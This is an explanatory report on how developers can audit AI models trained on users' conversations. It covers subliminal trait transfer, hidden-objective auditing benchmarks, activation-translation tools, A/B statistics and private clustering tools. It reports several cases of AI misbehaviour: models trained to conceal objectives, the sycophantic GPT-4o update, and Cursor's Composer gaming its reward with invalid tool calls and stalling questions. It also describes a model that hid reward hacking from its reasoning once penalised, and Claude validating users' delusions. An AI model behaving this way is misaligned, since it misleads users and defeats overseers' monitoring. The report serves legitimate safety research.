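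The effect can go beyond a single word. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student trained on numbers that answered the question with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests three open models, using chess moves as well as numbers. It compares each student with a control trained on the same kind of output from a model without the instruction, to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of simply training on numbers.

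Ordinary prose can carry a trait as well. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of text unrelated to its favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The increases were similar, at 18.1 and 12.8 points, when the text explicitly contradicted the teacher's preference. Removing records that mention a trait, or even keeping only records that argue against it, may therefore not stop a model from learning it.

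This may happen because the student absorbs a direction much like a persona vector. For *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers added such a direction to a teacher's activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on those numbers named cats about 20 times as often as the original model. When the researchers removed the student's own version of the direction while it answered, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

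This would also explain why the two models seem to need a common origin, since models with different training may not represent a trait in the same direction. So far the evidence comes from pairs that share a base model, and attempts to pass traits between different models have had mixed results, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The effect may also depend on the training technique. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights may face less risk. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on its models cannot show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

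These findings matter for users' conversations because a chatbot writes half of each one. A developer that trains a new model on well-rated conversations is often using text written by an older version of the same model, which may be close to the shared-origin condition. If the older version was sycophantic, its answers about spreadsheet formulas might pass on some of that sycophancy. But the experiments used numbers, chess moves and paraphrases, and mostly tested harmless traits such as a favourite animal. They do not show how strong the effect would be in rated conversations, where many different people wrote the other half.

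Developers who cannot read the data can still test the trained model, but a test can miss a trait the model has learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 favourite colours and found that a student model sometimes picks up a colour related to its teacher's. An auditor who tested only for the teacher's colour would miss the change. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that a learned trait can also disappear when the model is tested with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from the one used in training. It adds that existing ways of preventing the transfer require the developer to know the trait beforehand. One of them, for example, adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples.

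### Testing a model without seeing its data

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues held an auditing contest. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired the objective. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed the preference for chocolate had found one effect of the hidden objective but not the objective itself, which was to do whatever the model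 believed reward models would score highly.

Three of the four teams in the auditing contest succeeded. The team that failed could neither examine the model's internals nor search its training data. The other three could do both, so the contest doesn't show how much access to the data alone helped, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that auditors need the data.

In a follow-up, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them a sparse autoencoder that broke the model's activations down into features. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, and failed when its training text left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful version worked partly as an indirect way of searching the training data. If so, some of the evidence that seemed to come from the model's internals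 came from the data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well auditors could identify a model's hidden behaviour without seeing any of its training data. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model in 16 sessions per set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each session. A session counted as a success if any guess was right.

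| Tool added to ordinary chat | Sessions that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writes many prompts for which the target invents the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings that the target's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
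| Adjusting the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second model to produce a wide variety of prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but none matched these three. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence that the investigator failed to use, because the investigator seldom called the tool, could not tell useful output from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion.

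Results depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. For models trained on documents that described the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of sessions. For models trained on conversations that demonstrated it, the tool's gains over ordinary chat were modest, and they largely disappeared under the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession. Training on users' conversations is closer to training on demonstrations, so the lower figures are more relevant here. However, a model that becomes sycophantic by accident has not been trained to hide it.

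Behaviours that appear in ordinary answers were much easier to find. The investigator reliably detected flattery, attempts at emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting. Deference to users was harder to detect: the investigator found it in 17 of 64 sessions through chat alone, and in 41 when given the summaries from Petri, which holds longer conversations. A developer who tests for sycophancy with single questions could therefore detect flattery but miss deference under pressure.

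*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes a different approach, training an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The researchers developed it on models with other planted behaviours, then applied it to AuditBench, where it outperformed all the earlier tools. It got 50 of the 56 models to disclose their behaviour at least some of the time. An auditor who did not already know the behaviour would still have to separate the true reports from the false ones.

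No tool in AuditBench searches the training data, so the benchmark shows what auditors can achieve without the data but not how much the data would help. All its behaviours were planted through narrow training on a single theme. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident. A behaviour learned from feedback would be accidental in this sense.

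### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went back to the hidden-objective model and varied access to its data and its internals separately. They examined the internals with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. The first receives the activations, h, from one point in the target model and writes a short text about them. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average error:

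error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The model V writes the text, and the model R rebuilds the activations from it. A vague text gives R little information for this, so V learns to include more. But the formula does not reward V for being truthful, so the researchers had to check separately whether the texts were accurate.

AI agents with this tool found the hidden objective without access to the training data, which no earlier tool had reliably made possible. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated its activations, and found texts that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The tool also helped agents that could search all the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help in either case.

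Searching the data worked very well if the agent looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the pretraining text found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the translation tool didn't improve their results. Agents that could search everything did worse because they mainly searched the data from the later stages of training, apparently assuming that the fault came from there.

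This experiment is the best available evidence that examining a model's internals can replace reading its data, but it probably makes this look easier than it is. The researchers applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had found activity related to reward-model bias. The tool did not reveal the objective when they applied it at a later layer, and an auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The tool helped agents explain the odd behaviours, but it did not help them find significantly more.

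A case from Anthropic shows why an auditor would want access to both a model and its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it wrote anything in it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. They had found the fault by testing the model and inferred a likely cause from its internals, but they needed the data to confirm the cause and identify which records to fix.

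The translations usually get the general subject right but are unreliable in detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that further training did not reduce this rate. For example, a translation may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true.

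The tool can also expose the data it is supposed to spare people from reading. Its translations sometimes quote sentences from the original text word for word and can reveal a user's gender or occupation. An auditor can avoid this by running the tool on prompts written for the audit. But if a developer ran it on private conversations and let staff see the output, the staff would be reading parts of those conversations.

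Anthropic nevertheless uses tools of this kind to monitor models in production. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved towards safety work with near-term uses, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without visible reasoning, so its output reveals less about why it acted. The team does not yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

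### Which faults need the data?

Losing access to the data mainly delays an auditor who is looking for a common fault that shows in ordinary answers, such as flattery. Testing will probably find the fault, but only after training. By contrast, LMArena's preference for unsafe answers was visible in the ratings before anyone trained a model on them.

The loss is greater when a fault depends on an unusual condition, such as the trigger phrase in the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A tester is unlikely to type that phrase by chance, but someone who can search the training documents may notice it in 250 of them. Similarly, if someone has tampered with votes, a test may show that the model writes insecure code, but the developer needs the records to find and remove the votes responsible.

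Other faults appear only in the trained model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a model on harmless requests that would have reassured anyone reading them, but testing the model on harmful requests exposed the change in its behavior. Testing can also expose a trait that a model picks up from lists of numbers, provided the auditor tests for that trait or a closely related one.

Neither approach is likely to catch a trait that spreads through innocuous text and appears only under particular instructions, or in a form that nobody thought to test. For such traits, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the training text and testing that model directly. A developer can do this for chatbot conversations without reading them, as long as it records which model version wrote each answer.

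## What do aggregate statistics catch, and what do they miss?

A developer that cannot read its users' conversations can still gather statistics on them. Software can count ratings, refusals and return visits as they happen and show staff only the totals. These totals are easy to collect, and they cover every conversation instead of the few that a person has time to read.

### What a developer can count

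The simplest figure is the share of answers that get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Retention is the share of users who come back the next day or week, and the refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. Makers of coding tools can track edit rates, meaning how often the assistant changes a file and how often the programmer keeps the change. For anything harder to detect, a developer can run a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories such as "mentions self-harm", and report only the number in each. Staff can split any of these figures, for example by language, task or model version.

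Developers usually judge an update with an A/B test. They give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare statistics from the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance variation probably comes from the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the statistics the company compares. An A/B test measures change from the current version, so it cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

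Most of these figures can have more than one explanation. The refusal rate may fall because the model has stopped refusing harmless requests, or because it has started helping with dangerous ones. People may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it.

### Better on average, worse for some

Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot for advice, and 2,000 of them want approval for decisions that will hurt them. The invented figures below compare two versions of the model.

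| Group | Thumbs-up, old version | Thumbs-up, new version | Sound advice, old version | Sound advice, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,000 other users | 70% | 73% | 90% | 92% |
| 2,000 approval-seekers | 70% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Everyone | 70% | 73.3% | 90% | 91.0% |

Both averages improve, although the approval-seekers now get bad advice most of the time. Breaking down the ratings by group would be even more misleading, because the harmed group looks the most satisfied. Williams and colleagues' simulated users behaved in much this way. Only the figures for sound advice reveal the problem, and a person or program has to judge the model's responses to produce them.

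Milder harm is also hard to distinguish from chance. If n people use each version, and the rates are p₁ and p₂, the typical random error in the difference between them is

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Suppose an A/B test has 5,000 people on each version, including about 100 approval-seekers. The rate of sound advice to approval-seekers falls from 90 to 80 per cent, and nothing changes for anyone else. The overall rate drops by only 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.6 points, which is too small to notice. Among approval-seekers alone, the drop is 10 points with a standard error of 5, which is just large enough to attract attention.

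To look at that slice, however, the developer must know who belongs in it. Software can easily record a user's language, but not whether the user wants approval for a bad decision. If staff check every slice they can think of, some will show a difference by chance alone, about ten out of 200 at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 largely because the figures looked good. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

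OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested this explanation directly.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. The small group of users in the A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model felt its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI chose the figures over their impressions and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

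*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a more specific warning. Four of the employees said that people in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

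The A/B test was a weak check on this update. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, so a more flattering model could do well on both for the same reason.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users complained at once. One of them had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI does not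 say how much its usage figures contributed to the decision and how much users' complaints did.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had this fault. Comparing the March and April versions would therefore show at most that one was more sycophantic than the other, not that both were too sycophantic.

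Nobody was counting the most serious effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Company leaders got an early warning in March, when users emailed them about extraordinary conversations with the chatbot. After August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people, but even if all of them had switched from liking the chatbot to disliking it, overall approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points.

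The OpenAI case is evidence about metrics rather than limits on inspecting data, since the company does not say that privacy rules stopped it from inspecting anything, and its policies allow staff to review some conversations. It had both metrics and testers' impressions, and it relied on the metrics. A developer that could not read its data would have had even less evidence to check the metrics against.

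OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. That change should help with flattery users tire of, but not with flattery they keep enjoying.

### Training on users' reactions several times a day

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on live users much more frequently. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

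0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions was thus about the same as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain for programmers was fewer unwanted interruptions. But the reward measured acceptance, and Cursor cannot tell from a higher acceptance rate whether the accepted code was correct.

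In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, software collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor then runs automated tests on the new version and releases it if they show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

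In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delays by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but they describe two faults that the training produced.

The first involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer reads a file or uses the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples had no effect on training. If, for example, success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than having the example discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as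 failures.

Discarding those examples could also have distorted the statistics. If a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, its success rate is 60 per cent. If it then makes invalid tool calls on 20 of the tasks it would have failed, and the developer drops those 20, the rate rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, although the model has completed no more tasks. The developer could detect this by counting invalid calls separately.

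The second fault was that Composer asked more and more clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write, so it could safely put off a risky edit by asking a question. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another one a bad choice, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught this "through monitoring" and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

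Cursor published a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time, so a simple count probably alerted staff to the problem. Cursor does not explain how it discovered the broken tool calls, or say whether staff read transcripts in either case. Composer is therefore good evidence that a statistic can expose a learned fault, but not that developers can diagnose one without reading any records.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with gaming its reward, because real users trying to get something done will object, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is persuasive for coding, where a programmer can see that the assistant keeps asking questions instead of writing the program. It is much less persuasive for personal advice, where a harmful answer may be the one that pleases the user. They also argue that if the reward captures what users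 want, raising it must improve the model. The GPT-4o update gives reason to doubt that the reward does capture what users want.

The speed of the cycle also limits how much people can check. Four days passed between the start of the GPT-4o rollout and the start of the rollback. A developer releasing a version every five hours could release 19 in that time, and testers would have little time for each one. Automated tests and statistics would have to find most of the faults.

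### When training changes what the statistic measures

Google published a clear example of a misleading count in October 2026, though it did not involve user data. The company was studying reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can count how often that reasoning mentions a shortcut.

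Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; main results quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's actual solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

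If the 26 per cent increase fairly measures the rise in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the model had improved a lot, even though it was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

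The count of hacking terms stopped being informative once training acted on the words. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings, which it used as both a reward and a test. Both are examples of what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some statistics out of the reward and using them only to check the model. Even then, a check gradually becomes a target if staff keep choosing whichever version of the model does best on it.

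### What counting can find

Word counts can reveal a peculiar fault in a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

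OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but the numbers rose further with GPT-5.4. Staff then grouped the answers by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers did. This suggested that the training for that personality was the cause.

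OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit of mentioning creatures spread to answers without that personality, possibly because OpenAI had reused some of the model's answers as training examples.

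A program could do almost all of this without showing anyone a conversation. The slice was also more informative than casual reading, since a person who saw a single goblin in a chat would have had no reason to suspect a faulty reward. Once staff knew which figure to examine, they could trace the fault to its source quickly and with little effort by counting.

However, people noticed the fault before anyone measured it. Complaints prompted the first check, and a researcher suggested which word to count. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. A search of that model's training data then found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were also suspected of being overused, but most mentions of them turned out to be legitimate, which nobody could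 have learned from the count alone.

A developer could search for such words without guessing them in advance, by ranking every word by how much its frequency changed between two versions. This ranking would probably have put "goblin" near the top. It would be far less useful if a model had begun to use ordinary words to encourage bad decisions, because the change would be in what the sentences meant.

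## Can private clustering tools show how a model is misbehaving?

A private clustering tool sorts conversations by meaning, which a word count can't do. A language model summarises each conversation, then the tool groups similar summaries and shows staff only a description of each group and its size. The best-documented example is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) present it as a way to find "unknown unknowns", or problems nobody had thought to look for.

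### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery in a small town, asks Claude whether to borrow €80,000 to open a second shop. She mentions that the first shop loses money. Claude calls the plan exciting and drafts her loan application.

Clio first extracts facets, which are answers to a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Ordinary code computes some facets, such as the number of turns, and a language model writes the rest. Asked what task the user wants done, the model might write "assess a plan to expand a food business and draft a loan application". The model is instructed to leave out private information, so Marta's name and town should not appear in its answers. This is the first of Clio's four privacy layers.

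A smaller model converts the sentence into an embedding, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can run to many thousands. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Each round reduces the total spread:

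spread = Σ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding for conversation i, and c(xᵢ) is the centre of its group. Marta's conversation ends up near others about business plans and loans.

As a second privacy layer, Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. A stronger language model then reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. As the third layer, this model is again told to omit private details. As the fourth, another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can open "business strategy" and find "review business plans and write funding applications" inside it. The analyst can also colour a map of the clusters by another facet, such as language.

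An analyst would learn from this map that several hundred people wanted help with business plans. The map would not show that Claude encouraged Marta to borrow money for a failing business, because the question at the first step was about her task. Clio can turn up unexpected answers, but only to questions someone has chosen to ask. To find the flattery, someone would have to add a facet about the assistant, such as whether it pushed back at any point.

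### How accurate are the clusters?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, written to fit 20 broad topics. Clio formed its own small clusters and then assigned each one to a broad topic. It put 94 per cent of the conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. On a second artificial set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent across 18 topics. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

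Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several subjects, where they left out some of the user's requests. About 3 per cent of conversations in the clusters that reviewers examined did not clearly belong there.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for extracting facets. Reading that many conversations at two minutes each would take a person almost two years of full-time work. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from analysing a large share of its traffic. But the 94 per cent figure measures how well Clio identifies what a conversation is about, and an auditor needs to know whether the assistant behaved well in it.

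### What Clio caught first

Anthropic's first reported successes mostly involved misuse by its users. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. They also removed a network of automated accounts that used one elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

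Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags for each cluster. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests, including help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 per cent of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

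These were faults in the filters around the chat model, so they are not evidence that Clio can detect learned behaviour. But the same kind of comparison could help detect it. A developer could compare a reward model's scores with a stricter judge's and look for clusters where the reward model's scores are much higher.

Anthropic relaxed some of Clio's privacy protections to catch misuse. Under the rules Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, safety runs have no minimum cluster size and skip the final privacy audit of the clusters. Authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, and a few may read conversations flagged as violations. In the spam case, an ordinary run might well have shown the suspicious cluster, because it was large and involved many accounts. But investigators had to examine the accounts to establish that they were coordinated.

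These exceptions also matter for poisoning. If one account cast 200 dishonest votes on the same subject, an ordinary run would discard a cluster of only those conversations because they all came from one user. A safety run could keep the cluster, if someone thought to run one on the feedback.

### Asking what the assistant did

Anthropic's researchers have since used the same methods to study Claude's own conduct. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 whose answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values expressed in each conversation's answers, meaning considerations that seemed to guide them, such as thoroughness or patient wellbeing. It found 3,307 distinct values, and human reviewers judged its extractions accurate 98.8 per cent of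 the time.

Most of the results were reassuring, if unsurprising. The most common value was helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3 per cent, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1 per cent of cases. Huang and colleagues say that further research is needed to establish whether this was appropriate or sycophantic. The label alone can't show which, because a conversation in which Claude echoes a user's wish for authenticity gets the same label either way.

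The method was more informative about rare behaviour. Huang and colleagues found a few values that Anthropic did not want Claude to express, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Most occurred about 0.01 per cent of the time, which would be roughly 30 of the 308,210 conversations. The researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. A label such as "amorality" does not show whether a user manipulated the model or training gave it the trait. The tasks these conversations shared provided a clue, but someone still had to investigate.

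### Conversations that could lead people astray

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a harm much closer to those a model can learn from feedback. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and asked whether each could "disempower" the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with Claude's, or leaving Claude to make a decision that depended on the user's values.

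A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on every kind of harm and described what happened, and Clio clustered the descriptions. By filtering and rating the conversations before clustering them, Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem in Marta's case, where a cluster about business plans hid the assistant's behaviour.

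The resulting clusters are the best published evidence that such a tool can describe how a model misbehaves. In one, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it wrote people's romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. The descriptions also pointed to a cause, because they showed Claude distorting beliefs mainly by validating what users already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. That gives a developer more to act on than a rise in a general "harm score" would.

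Severe cases were rare. Claude had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

### What the ratings rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of harm and consistent across subjects.

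Users' ratings also depended on whether they noticed the harm. Approval was above average in conversations where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where the user had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, as when people sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Training a model on these ratings might therefore discourage it from giving advice that quickly goes wrong, but encourage it to reinforce delusions that users never come to doubt.

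This result is more valuable to an auditor than the clusters themselves. Running classifiers on half a million rated conversations revealed a reason to distrust the ratings, without anyone having to read every conversation. The evidence is still indirect, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and users did not see a less harmful answer for comparison. People who enjoy being agreed with may also give more thumbs-up ratings in general.

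Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model had learned the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model to choose the best. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so it neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it. This result is less certain than the one about ratings because the prompts were artificial and the program that graded the answers was inconsistent.

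The study cannot show that training caused any of the behaviour. Among rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and users also disclosed more personal distress over the same period. Different people may have started giving feedback, or the same people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. A developer could separate these explanations by giving old and new versions of the model the same prompts.

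### Who checks the classifier?

To validate their classifier, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as that person 74 per cent of the time, and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test because each scale had only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would pass whenever the person chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

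The researchers deliberately included many severe cases in this test, so it does not show how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary conversations. They also found that some cluster summaries did not accurately reflect the transcripts, and they warn against treating their rates as precise. Even this limited check required someone to read real conversations, taken from feedback users had submitted.

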